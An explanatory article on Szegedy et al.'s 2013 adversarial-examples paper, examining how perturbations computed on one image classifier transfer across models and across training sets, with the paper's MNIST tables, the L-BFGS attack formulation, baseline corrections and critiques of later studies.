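# Szegedy et al. (2013) on adversarial examples: generalisation across models and across training sets

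## Adversarial examples and the two ways they can generalise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. In a photograph, the change can be too faint for a person to notice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy et al. (2013) showed ordinary-looking pictures, each altered by a tiny computed amount, that a neural network all labelled "ostrich". They also reported that many such images fool networks other than the one used to create them. Some of these networks had a different design or different starting weights, and some had learned from entirely different images. Generalisation across models and generalisation across training sets are separate findings, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

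### How an image classifier works, and how to fool one

An image classifier is a function that takes an image as a list of numbers and returns a score for each class. The list has one number per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A neural network is a function of this kind, built from layers of simple arithmetic. Its scores depend on adjustable numbers called weights, of which there are often millions.

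Training determines a network's weights. Engineers assemble a training set of images with correct labels and choose a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the right answers. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training starts from random weights, computes the gradient on some of the training images, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Engineers then measure the network's error rate on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training. Hyperparameters are the settings that engineers fix in advance, such as the number of layers or the penalty on large weights. The architecture is the overall plan of layers and connections.

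An attacker can apply the same calculus to the image, holding the weights fixed and computing the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel to find which pixels to brighten or darken to increase the error. Let f be the classifier, x the image and y its correct class. The attacker wants a small change to the image, called a perturbation r, such that f(x) = y but f(x + r) ≠ y. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one, as with the ostriches.

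Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change to an image by its distortion, the root mean square change per pixel (the square root of the average squared change). At a distortion of 0.05, a typical pixel changes by a twentieth of the full range from dark to light. Later studies more often cap the largest change at any single pixel. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attack methods, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) set that cap at 16/255, or about 0.063, so the distortion cannot exceed that value either.

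The 2013 method searches for the smallest perturbation that produces the wrong class, while an attack with a fixed limit on perturbation size raises the loss as much as that limit allows. This difference matters when the perturbation is tried on a second model, because one that barely fools the first model can fail on another that differs only slightly.

### The 2013 paper

Christian Szegedy and six co-authors, among them Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow, submitted the paper to the 2014 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which asked authors to post their work on the preprint server arXiv first. ICLR's *Important Dates* gave 20 December 2013 as the deadline. The first version is time-stamped 3:36 a.m. UTC on 21 December, when it was still the evening of the 20th in North America. Revisions followed on 3 January, 13 February and 19 February 2014, the last a day after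 the period for answering reviewers closed. ICLR met in Banff, Canada, that April, and its *conference program* (2014) lists the paper among the posters for the evening of Tuesday the 15th.

The paper's title refers to two properties. The first is that single units in a network's upper layers carry no more meaning than random combinations of those units. The second is that adversarial examples exist and can also fool networks other than the one they were made for. Battista Biggio and colleagues had already published gradient-based attacks against other kinds of classifier, but the breadth of the effect in deep networks was new.

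Szegedy and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the same perturbation can fool "a different network, that was trained on a different subset of the dataset". This sentence combines two changes, one to the network and one to its training data. In the body of the paper, they tested each in its own experiment, under the names cross-model generalisation and cross-training-set generalisation, and found that many adversarial examples still fooled the new network in both.

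### Why anyone should be surprised

The attacker computes a perturbation from the exact weights of one network, which depend on its random initialisation, hyperparameters and training images. Retraining from a different initialisation produces quite different weights, even if the test error barely changes. A natural guess is therefore that the perturbation exploits flaws peculiar to that training run, and that a second network would have different flaws.

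A 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so a perturbation is a direction in a 784-dimensional space. Two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√784, or 1/28, which puts the angle within a couple of degrees of 90. If the weak directions of two networks were unrelated, a perturbation computed on the first would affect the second much like random noise of the same size.

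Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations do. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, who led a reading group on the paper at Carnegie Mellon University in November 2014, compared two rows of its digits in his *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*. Accuracy was zero on the adversarial digits, which had a distortion of 0.063, and 51% on the noisy ones, which had a distortion of 0.1. He concluded that the structure of the change mattered, not just its magnitude. One of his listeners, David Choi, wondered whether most points in a high-dimensional space are simply close to some decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes. That could explain why every network has adversarial examples, but not why two networks have the same ones.

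Adversarial examples need to be tested both across models and across training sets, because a perturbation could exploit an accident of either the model or the training sample. Suppose that in one training set the pictures of ostriches happen to be slightly brighter in one corner. Any network trained on that set might learn the coincidence, whatever its architecture. A perturbation that brightens the corner would then fool all of these networks, but not one whose training images lack the coincidence. Now suppose that the accident lies in the architecture, such as a design that blurs every image in its first layer. Retraining that design on new pictures would not remove the blur, so a perturbation that exploits it would still work on the retrained network but fail on a network of another design.

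### Two changes, four cases

An attacker computes an adversarial example on a source model, which many papers call the surrogate, and then tries it on a different model, called the target model or victim. If the example fools the target too, it transfers. "Transfer" is a later term that covers any change of model, training data or both, so a grid helps distinguish these cases.

| | Same training data | No training examples in common |
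|---|---|---|
| **Same model set-up** | The source model itself; no transfer involved | Cross-training-set generalisation |
| **Different architecture, hyperparameters or initial weights** | Cross-model generalisation | Both changes at once |

Success in the lower left cell shows that the perturbation does not depend on one model's peculiarities, but it may still exploit a coincidence in the shared training images. Success in the upper right cell rules out that coincidence, but the perturbation may still depend on a peculiarity of the model's design. The lower right cell is the hardest for an attacker. Success there shows that neither a coincidence in the images nor a peculiarity of the design fully explains the effect, whereas failure does not show which change caused it. The boundary between the cells is also less sharp than it appears in the table, because an experiment that draws fresh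 initial weights along with fresh data has, strictly, changed the model slightly too.

Papers that use similar labels do not always test the same kind of generalisation. Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested five detectors of deepfakes, which are pictures or videos of people that AI has altered or generated. They sorted their results into four cases that resemble the grid: same or different dataset, same or different architecture. But all five detectors were trained on one collection, FaceForensics++, and the second collection, Celeb-DF-V2, supplied only images to attack. Between detectors of different architecture, their strongest attack had a success rate of 89.8% on images from FaceForensics++ and 66.7% on images from Celeb-DF-V2. These rates include images the target already got wrong. The drop is evidence about unfamiliar test images, but not about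 generalisation across training sets, because the training set stayed the same.

Pretraining also makes the two kinds of generalisation harder to separate. Engineers often train a network on a large general dataset and then adapt its weights to a specific task, so two models that share no task images can still have millions of pretraining images in common. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, designed an experiment to separate these influences. They trained 60 detectors, one for every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five sets of deepfakes. That gave 3,540 pairs of source and target, counting each direction separately because an example may transfer more easily from A to B than from B to A.

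They then compared pairs that were alike in every other respect. Under one of their two attacks, shared pretraining raised the transfer rate by 21.25 percentage points, slightly more than the 19.03 points for shared deepfake training data. Under the other attack, an identical architecture made the largest difference, at 22.34 points. All these rates exclude images that the target misclassified before the attack. Given these figures, pretraining images should count as training data, so a pair of models with common pretraining does not fit neatly in the right-hand column.

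### Why a transfer rate needs a baseline

The transfer rate is the share of adversarial examples that the target model misclassifies. On its own it can be badly misleading, because it includes images that the target would misclassify without any perturbation. For example, a target might misclassify 200 of 1,000 clean images, and 300 of the adversarial examples computed from them on a source model. The raw transfer rate is 30%, but the error rate was already 20% without the attack. If the original 200 images are still misclassified, the attack changed the outcome on 100 of the other 800, or 12.5%. If random noise of similar size makes the target misclassify 60 of those 800, the special structure of the adversarial perturbation accounts for only about 40 images, or 5% of the 800.

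The missing quantity is the baseline error, which is the target's error on the same inputs without perturbation or with random noise of similar size. Some papers plot it next to their results, as in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021), where the baseline is the misclassification rate of clean images. Others correct for it in the count itself, as Mamede and colleagues did to separate failures caused by the attack from errors the detector was already making.

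The formula that Wang and colleagues use has no such exclusion, which can inflate the success rate against a network that misclassifies many images without any attack. They computed adversarial examples on one network, ResNet-50, and tested them on others. A basic attack, I-FGSM, had a success rate of 36.5% against VGG-16, an ordinary network, and 39.7% against a network defended by adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training set. A much stronger attack, GRA, reached 84.6% against VGG-16 but only 49.7% against the defended network. The most likely explanation for the defended network's higher rate under I-FGSM and small increase under GRA is that it misclassifies a large share of the images with no attack at all. Results from targeted attacks support this explanation. A clean image is seldom misclassified as the one class an attacker has chosen, so the baseline is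 close to zero, and four image-transforming attacks designed for targeted use had success rates of at most 0.2% against the same defended network.

A similar choice arises with the source model, since some perturbations fail to fool even that model and it is debatable whether to count them. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports both counts, with one table for the examples that fooled the source and another for every candidate. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses a stricter definition. With f as the source and g as the target, it defines the transfer rate as the probability that g(x + r) ≠ y, given that f(x) = y, g(x) = y and f(x + r) ≠ y. Without those conditions, the rate would vary with the accuracy of both models and the strength of the attack on the source, so rates from different settings would not be comparable.

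A noise test is still needed after discarding the images that a model gets wrong. Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, kept only images that all seven of their networks classified correctly, which left 19,025, or about 38% of the validation images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Ordinary random noise and changes of contrast made at least one network change its answer on 9,615 of these images, about half. Images could fail this test easily, because each pixel could change by up to 38/255 and only one of the seven networks had to change its answer. Still, with the same networks and attacks, adversarial examples made from the fragile half transferred very differently from those made from the other half. Ozbulak and colleagues found that measured transfer success can differ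 by as much as 12.5% depending on which 1,000 images a researcher draws.

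## The 2013 test across models

Szegedy and colleagues ran their cross-model test on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. They trained six classifiers, computed adversarial examples against each, and counted how many of these the other five misclassified. Not counting the errors each classifier made anyway, the adversarial examples transferred clearly between some pairs of models and hardly at all between others.

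### Computing the smallest perturbation

The attacker starts with an image x and a wrong label l, and looks for the closest image that the classifier assigns to l. In symbols, the problem is:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here m is the number of pixels, and ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Dividing ‖r‖₂ by √m, which is 28 for an MNIST digit, gives the distortion. The second condition keeps every pixel between black and white.

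The first condition is hard to work with, because a predicted label jumps from one class to another and has no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with the loss, which changes smoothly and is low when the classifier confidently assigns the label l:

minimise c|r| + loss(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant c sets how heavily changes to the image are penalised. For a given c, Szegedy et al. solved the problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, an optimisation method that uses the last few gradients to estimate how the gradient is changing, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. The box constraint keeps the pixel values in range. After solving for one value of c, they checked whether the classifier assigned l to the result, then repeated this with another c.

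Szegedy et al. wrote that they were looking for the minimum c that fools the classifier, but the smallest perturbation actually comes from the largest c that still fools it. Suppose an image has one pixel, which changes by r, and the classifier's log-odds for l against the true label are 20(r − 0.3), so it switches to l once r passes 0.3. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability of l. At c = 15, the sum of c|r| and the loss is smallest at r ≈ 0.245, which is too small to fool the classifier. At c = 10, the solution is on the decision boundary, at r = 0.3. At c = 1, it is r ≈ 0.447, and the classifier gives l a probability of 95%. Every c below 10 fools the classifier, but a lower c moves the image further past the boundary.

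The same confusion appears in a later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). It also multiplies the size of the perturbation by c, yet its procedure raises c until it finds an adversarial example. If one value of c fails, raising it only makes the perturbation smaller. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) avoids the problem by giving only the goal of the search, which is to find the c that yields an adversarial example at minimum distance.

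Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, put the constant on the loss term instead, so they look for the lowest value that works. Their algorithm starts with a tiny constant and doubles it until the attack succeeds. It then repeatedly halves the interval between a value that fails and one that succeeds. Each trial runs L-BFGS for at most 150 iterations, starting from the last solution.

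According to Szegedy and colleagues, the method would be exact for a convex loss, meaning a bowl-shaped one with no separate dips where the search could get stuck. Networks with hidden layers do not have a convex loss, so the search may settle on a larger perturbation than necessary. The "minimum" distortions found for these networks are therefore upper limits on the true minimum.

### The six models

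| Model | Type | Training error | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC10(10⁻⁴) | Softmax, weak weight decay | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| FC10(10⁻²) | Softmax, stronger weight decay | 10% | 9.4% | 0.1 |
| FC10(1) | Softmax, extreme weight decay | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 |
| FC100-100-10 | Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 100 units | 0% | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| FC200-200-10 | Sigmoid network, two hidden layers of 200 units | 0% | 1.54% | 0.065 |
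| AE400-10 | Autoencoder layer of 400 units with a softmax classifier | 0.57% | 1.9% | 0.086 |

The first three models are linear classifiers. Each class's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities. The models differ only in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and the number in brackets gives its strength. Szegedy and colleagues made the penalty on FC10(1) extremely strong to see whether adversarial examples would still exist. Adversarial examples did still exist, but they needed more than twice the distortion of those for FC10(10⁻⁴), and the classifier got a fifth of ordinary digits wrong.

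The two sigmoid networks apply an S-shaped function to the sums in each hidden layer. The last model starts with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input without using labels. Szegedy and colleagues then trained a softmax classifier on the autoencoder's output without changing the first layer.

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, recreated part of this table with L-BFGS attacks on 300 images per model. They found larger distortions of 0.123, 0.178 and 0.278 for the three softmax classifiers, and 0.086 and 0.087 for the two networks with hidden layers. Stronger weight decay again went with larger distortions, but the softmax figures were nearly double those from 2013. Bell and colleagues' models differed from the originals in that they used a different activation function, scaled the weight decay differently and were trained for a fixed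 number of passes.

Their perturbations may also have overshot the boundary. They measured how much random noise an image could take while at least 70% of its noisy copies kept the same predicted label. For the softmax classifier with the strongest weight decay, the average noise level was 12.22 for adversarial examples and 1.92 for ordinary digits. If an image were on the boundary of a linear classifier, at least half of its noisy copies would get a different label, however weak the noise. Many of the adversarial examples were therefore probably well past the boundary, while the 2013 figures come from a search for examples just across it.

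### How much of the error is transfer

The next table gives the main result. Each row gives one target model's error, and each column except the last three is for adversarial examples computed on one source model. The last three columns give the errors without a perturbation and with Gaussian noise of two sizes. The bottom row gives the size of the change to the images.

| Target | FC10(10⁻⁴) | FC10(10⁻²) | FC10(1) | FC100-100-10 | FC200-200-10 | AE400-10 | *No perturbation* | *Noise* | *Stronger noise* |
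|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC10(10⁻⁴) | 100% | 87.1% | 71.9% | 28.9% | 38.2% | 23.4% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| FC10(10⁻²) | 11.7% | 100% | 76.2% | 13.7% | 14% | 16% | 10% | 10.1% | 11.3% |
| FC10(1) | 22.7% | 35.2% | 100% | 21.1% | 23.8% | 24.8% | 21.2% | 18.3% | 22.7% |
| FC100-100-10 | 2% | 35.9% | 48.1% | 100% | 20.3% | 9.4% | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| FC200-200-10 | 3.9% | 27.3% | 47% | 6.6% | 100% | 6.6% | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
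| AE400-10 | 2.7% | 9.8% | 34.4% | 2% | 2.7% | 100% | 0.57% | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| *Distortion* | 0.062 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.058 | 0.065 | 0.086 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The 100% entries are each model's error on its own adversarial examples, so they don't measure transfer. The images come from the training set, so the training error is the right baseline. The two sigmoid networks classified every training image correctly, so every error in their rows is due to a perturbation.

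The attack is designed to produce a particular label l, but the table counts any wrong answer. Cosma Shalizi missed this distinction in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, where he described the test as checking whether the second network also predicts l, which would be much harder to achieve. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, found that an attacker's chosen label rarely transfers, even when the example fools the target model.

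Some error rates that look high are close to the target model's error on clean images. Examples made on FC100-100-10 give FC10(1) an error of 21.1%, but FC10(1) already misclassifies 21.2% of clean training images, so there is no sign of transfer. For the same target, examples from FC10(10⁻⁴) add only 1.5 percentage points, and those from FC200-200-10 add 2.6. Similarly, examples from the two sigmoid networks give FC10(10⁻²) errors of 13.7% and 14%, against 10% on clean images.

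Other rates do show real transfer between models. Adversarial examples made for FC200-200-10 give FC100-100-10 an error of 20.3%, compared with 0% on clean images and 0% under noise of 0.1, which is larger than the adversarial distortion of 0.065. The same examples raise the error of FC10(10⁻⁴) from 6.7% to 38.2%. If the images it already misclassified stayed misclassified, the perturbations caused errors on about 34% of the rest. Examples made for the autoencoder-based model raise the same classifier's error by 16.7 percentage points.

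Szegedy and colleagues found the autoencoder-based model the most resilient of the six, but not fully immune. Examples from FC10(10⁻⁴) and from both sigmoid networks raised its error by about two points or less. Only FC10(1) examples raised it by more than ten points, to 34.4%.

These subtractions give net changes, because a perturbation can correct some of a model's mistakes while causing new ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping only inputs that every system classifies correctly before the attack, but the 2013 averages are not detailed enough for that test.

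The number of images tested is also uncertain. Szegedy and colleagues said they measured the errors on distorted training sets, which suggests all 60,000 images. However, of the 25 transfer rates they reported to a tenth of a percentage point, 22 match a multiple of 1/256 after rounding, when about six would match by chance. For example, 20.3% is 52 out of 256. They may therefore have tested only 256 images. A rate near 20% would then have a standard error of 2.5 points, so chance could easily explain the small rises for FC10(1), but not the rise from 0% to 20.3% for FC100-100-10. A small sample would also explain why FC10(1) appears to do better on noisy images, with an error of 18.3%, than on clean ones.

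The noise columns also show that a figure in Shalizi's notes is wrong. He wrote that accuracy on a set of digits fell to 51% with noise of size 0.1, but in the paper the size is 1. At 0.1, neither sigmoid network made any errors. The contrast with adversarial digits is therefore much greater than he reported, since noise about sixteen times as large as the adversarial distortion still left half of the digits correctly classified.

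### Direction and size

Transfer depends heavily on which model is the source. FC200-200-10 examples fool FC100-100-10 on 20.3% of images, but the reverse rate is only 6.6%. The difference is even larger between two of the softmax classifiers. FC10(10⁻⁴) has an error of 87.1% on examples from FC10(10⁻²), which is 80.4 points above its baseline. FC10(10⁻²) has an error of 11.7% on examples from FC10(10⁻⁴), only 1.7 points above its own baseline. A single measure of how similar two models are could not explain the results in both directions.

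Much of this asymmetry may come from the size of the perturbations. The attacker used the smallest perturbation found for each source, so models that were harder to fool produced larger changes. FC10(1) examples have the largest distortion, at 0.14, and transfer best to every target except FC10(10⁻⁴). FC100-100-10, for instance, has an error of 48.1% on them. The error rises more than ten points above the baseline in 13 of the 30 source-target pairs, and nine of those 13 use examples from FC10(10⁻²) or FC10(1), the two sources with the largest distortions.

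The direction of a perturbation clearly matters as well as its size. Random noise of 0.3 is more than twice as large as the FC10(1) perturbations, yet it gives FC100-100-10 an error of only 5%. The source model also matters when distortions are nearly equal. Examples from FC10(10⁻⁴) and FC200-200-10 had distortions of 0.062 and 0.065, but fooled FC100-100-10 at rates of 2% and 20.3%, respectively. Autoencoder examples had a larger distortion, 0.086, but fooled the same model at a rate of only 9.4%.

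*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) made a fairer comparison by giving every source model the same limit on perturbation size. It tested a range of classifiers, including support vector machines, on MNIST images of eights and nines. Each type of classifier had a strongly and a weakly regularised version, where regularisation means any restraint on a model's complexity, such as weight decay. The attack pushed each image as far into the wrong class as the limit allowed, instead of stopping at the decision boundary.

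On average, examples from the strongly regularised source models still transferred better. The effect was clearest at a medium limit equivalent to a distortion of about 0.071, close to several of the 2013 values. The proposed reason is that these models learn smoother functions, which approximate other models better. Fooling strongly regularised models also took larger perturbations. Both effects would favour FC10(1) as a source in the 2013 table, which cannot separate them. The later experiment does not isolate the effect of changing the model either, because its source and target models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 images.

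Large perturbations may also damage the image itself, making it harder for any classifier to recognise. To reduce this risk, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* limits the change to 4/255 per pixel, or about 0.016, in its main test. All the average distortions in the 2013 table are well above that, though simple digits generally need larger changes than photographs do.

### What the models did and did not vary

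Szegedy and colleagues claimed that a "relatively large fraction" of adversarial examples fool networks with different hyperparameters (number of layers, regularisation or initial weights). Their table provides much more evidence for some of these than for others.

The three softmax classifiers provide the cleanest test of regularisation because they share an architecture and differ only in weight decay. Their loss is convex, so training them to convergence should give the same result from any initial weights. Transfer between them ranges from 1.5 to 80.4 points above the baseline. In each pair, it is stronger from the more heavily regularised model to the less regularised one than in the other direction.

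The pairs of models with different numbers of layers each compare a softmax classifier with a sigmoid network, but they also differ in weight decay and number of units. Adversarial examples still transfer substantially within several of these pairs, even between a linear classifier and a network with two hidden layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, later attributed such transfer to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks.

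No pair in the table differs only in its initial weights. The closest pair is FC100-100-10 and FC200-200-10, which have the same depth and weight decay but different widths. Their transfer rates of 20.3% and 6.6% therefore combine the effects of width and initialisation. The paper's split-data experiment also involved retrained networks, but their training images differed too. Later researchers compared networks that differ only in their random seed.

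The table also contains no convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image and were the standard design for image recognition at the time. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that they did not yet have convolutional results for MNIST, but that their first qualitative experiments with AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, suggested similar behaviour. The ostrich pictures, which they chose at random and did not filter afterwards, came from AlexNet. Over 64 examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065, roughly a ninth of the smallest MNIST figure and less than two steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale.

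Szegedy et al. gave a second demonstration on QuocNet, a network with about a billion weights, trained without labels on roughly ten million YouTube images. They used the features in QuocNet's last layer to train a classifier to separate cars from everything else, then altered pictures of cars so that the classifier no longer recognised them. Both demonstrations show that large networks have adversarial examples, but the paper gives no error rate on a second network for either, so neither measures transfer.

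Later replications have the same limit, because their figures come from attacking each network with its own adversarial examples. Bell and colleagues attacked nine convolutional networks on MNIST and found average distortions between 0.09 and 0.12, slightly above those for their two non-convolutional networks with hidden layers. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, also ran the L-BFGS attack on VGG16, a later convolutional network for ImageNet, and measured an average distortion of 0.0107 over 112 examples. These figures confirm that tiny perturbations can fool convolutional networks.

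## The 2013 test across training sets

All six classifiers in the cross-model test were trained on the same 60,000 digits, so a quirk of those digits could explain why adversarial examples transferred between them. Szegedy and colleagues noted this and trained networks on two non-overlapping sets of digits. Adversarial examples still transferred between networks trained on different sets, though weakly. With the smallest perturbations that fooled the network they were made for, networks trained on the other set had an error rate of 5% to 8%, compared with about 2.4% under random noise. With perturbations enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, the error rate was 22% to 50%.

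### Three networks and two halves of MNIST

Szegedy and colleagues divided the MNIST training images into two halves of 30,000, called P1 and P2, and trained three networks on them.

| Network | Short name here | Training half | Error on P1 | Error on P2 | Test error | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC100-100-10 | Narrow P1 | P1 | 0% | 2.4% | 2% | 0.062 |
| FC123-456-10 | Wide P1 | P1 | 0% | 2.5% | 2.1% | 0.059 |
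| FC100-100-10 | P2 | P2 | 2.3% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.058 |

Like the sigmoid networks in the first test, all three networks have two hidden layers. FC100-100-10 has about 90,000 weights and FC123-456-10 about 158,000. They differ much less than some pairs in the first test, where one model was a linear classifier and the other had hidden layers.

The third network makes it possible to test both changes at once. Narrow P1 and wide P1 differ only in layer widths, narrow P1 and P2 differ only in training data, and wide P1 and P2 differ in both. Each pair is tested in both directions, which gives six transfer rates.

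As in the first test, Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS to look for the smallest perturbation that fooled each source network, but this time they perturbed images from the test set, which none of the three networks had trained on. Images from P1 would have made the comparison unfair, because the two P1 networks classify all of them correctly, while the P2 network gets 2.3% wrong before any attack. On test images, all three start from an error of about 2%. The two sigmoid networks in the first test started from 0%, so the rates from the two experiments are not directly comparable.

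The three networks are almost equally accurate, but they can still be different functions. At Cosma Shalizi's reading group in 2014, a listener asked whether adversarial examples were related to stability, meaning how much the result of training changes when the data change. According to *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, Shalizi replied that stability is a property of the risk, a classifier's average error, and not of the classifier as a function. The split-data test illustrates his distinction. Training on one half of MNIST instead of the other changed the test error by only 0.1 percentage points, but on adversarial examples made for the narrow P1 network, the error was 100% for that network and 5.9% for the P2 network.

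### Error rates by what changed

The next table groups the six transfer rates by what differs between source and target. Each rate includes images that the target would have misclassified anyway. The noise columns give the target's error on test images with Gaussian noise.

| What changed | Source | Target | Minimum distortion | Noise of 0.06 | Amplified to 0.1 | Noise of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
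| Layer widths | Narrow P1 | Wide P1 | 26.2% | 2.6% | 98% | 2.8% |
| Layer widths | Wide P1 | Narrow P1 | 6.25% | 2.2% | 96% | 2.6% |
| Training data | Narrow P1 | P2 | 5.9% | 2.4% | 43% | 2.7% |
| Training data | P2 | Narrow P1 | 8.2% | 2.2% | 27% | 2.6% |
| Both | Wide P1 | P2 | 5.1% | 2.4% | 22% | 2.7% |
| Both | P2 | Wide P1 | 8.2% | 2.6% | 50% | 2.8% |

At minimum distortion, the average rate is about 16% when only the widths change, 7% when only the data change and just under 7% when both change. Changing the training data therefore appears to hinder an attacker more than changing the layer widths does, and changing both appears to hinder an attacker only slightly more than changing the data alone.

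The first of these conclusions depends on a single result, the 26.2% from narrow P1 to wide P1. The rate from wide P1 to narrow P1 is only 6.25%. That is lower than the 8.2% from P2 to narrow P1, even though the P2 network was trained on different images. The other five rates all lie between 5.1% and 8.2%, so without the 26.2% it would be hard to tell the three kinds of change apart.

The direction of the asymmetry is also puzzling. The narrower network was the better source here, but in the cross-model test the wider FC200-200-10 was a better source against FC100-100-10 than the other way round. The better source had slightly larger perturbations in both cases, which may explain part of the difference. The rest could be due to chance differences in how each network trained.

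Training a network from scratch on new data also changes its initial weights. Szegedy and colleagues trained every network from scratch, and they had no pair with the same widths and the same data but different initial weights. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, later ran that comparison on MNIST with convolutional networks. They trained one source and 100 targets that differed only in their initial weights, then made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images. The examples lay very close to the source's decision boundary, much like those from 2013. On average, an example changed a target's answer only 8% of the time.

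When the networks in the 2013 test were trained on different data, minimally distorted adversarial examples gave error rates about four and six points above the target network's error on clean images. These increases are close to Katzir and Elovici's figure, although their networks and attack were different. New initial weights alone might therefore reduce transfer to roughly this level when perturbations are as small as possible, and the change of training data may have reduced it little or no further.

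### Amplifying the perturbations

Because perturbations that barely fool the source can easily fail on the target, Szegedy and colleagues also tried larger ones with the same direction. If x is the original image and x′ the adversarial example, they wrote the enlarged version as:

x + 0.1 (x′ − x) / ‖x′ − x‖₂

As printed, this formula would shrink the perturbations. If ‖·‖₂ is the usual Euclidean norm, the new perturbation has a total length of 0.1. For an MNIST digit, that is a distortion of 0.1/28, or about 0.0036, roughly a seventeenth of the original size. The formula gives the stated distortion of 0.1 only if the norm is the root mean square change per pixel. The researchers almost certainly computed it this way, since every source model still had an error of 100% on its own amplified examples.

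The second slip is in the size of the increase. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that the step magnified the distortion by 40% on average, from 0.06 to 0.1, but that is a rise of about 67%. They may have divided the difference by 0.1 instead of 0.06. Neither slip affects the error rates, but anyone who repeated the experiment with a 40% increase would stop at 0.084 and probably find less transfer.

The formula also gives every perturbation the same final size, a distortion of 0.1. It multiplies a perturbation of 0.04 by 2.5 and one of 0.08 by 1.25. It would shrink any perturbation larger than 0.1, which would then probably no longer fool the source. The 100% error rates suggest that few images, if any, needed perturbations that large. Equal sizes also make the sources easier to compare than in the cross-model test, where sources that were harder to fool got larger perturbations.

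After amplification, the perturbations cause an error of 96% or 98% on a target network that differs only in its layer widths. The error is 43% or 27% when only the training data differs, and 22% or 50% when both differ. Noise of the same size causes errors of at most 2.8%, so the direction of the perturbation accounts for nearly all of the effect.

Damage to the images is unlikely to explain these errors. Goodfellow and colleagues changed MNIST pixels by up to 0.25 and reported that people could still read the digits easily. The networks also performed well with noise of 0.1.

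The amplified rates also help separate the effect of initial weights from that of training data. The narrow and wide P1 networks could not have started from the same weights, because their layers have different sizes, yet amplified examples transferred almost perfectly between them. Different initial weights therefore cannot explain why the transfer rate falls to 43% or 27% when the widths stay the same and the data change. At this distortion, the training data themselves seem to affect transfer.

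Changing both the width and the training data gives an average of 36%, against 35% for changing only the data, but the individual results go in opposite directions. Against the P2 network, examples from narrow P1 reach 43% and those from wide P1 only 22%, so also changing the width roughly halves the rate. Examples from the P2 network reach 27% against narrow P1 and 50% against wide P1, so here the change of width nearly doubles it. The wide network was a worse source and an easier target than the narrow one. With only one network of each kind, it is impossible to tell whether this comes from its width or its particular training run.

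### How precise the rates are

As in the cross-model test, the error rates suggest a sample of only 256 images, here out of the 10,000 in the test set. The five distinct transfer rates at minimum distortion all match whole numbers of images out of 256:

| Reported rate | Images out of 256 | Exact share |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1% | 13 | 5.08% |
| 5.9% | 15 | 5.86% |
| 6.25% | 16 | 6.25% |
| 8.2% | 21 | 8.20% |
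| 26.2% | 67 | 26.17% |

A rate rounded to a tenth of a percentage point has about a one in four chance of matching a multiple of 1/256, so the chance that five unrelated rates all match is about one in a thousand. No smaller sample size fits all five rates, and the next size that does is 512. This arithmetic suggests a sample size of 256, but the paper does not confirm it.

The noise rates must have a different origin, because 2.2%, 2.4%, 2.6% and 2.8% are all impossible with a single pass over 256 images. Six errors would be 2.3% and seven would be 2.7%. Szegedy and colleagues may well have added noise to the whole test set, which takes almost no computing time, and run the much slower L-BFGS search on only a few hundred images.

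With 256 images, chance has a noticeable effect on the low rates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology gives a suitable formula in NIST's *Confidence intervals*, known as the Wilson method. For an observed share p in a sample of n, the limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

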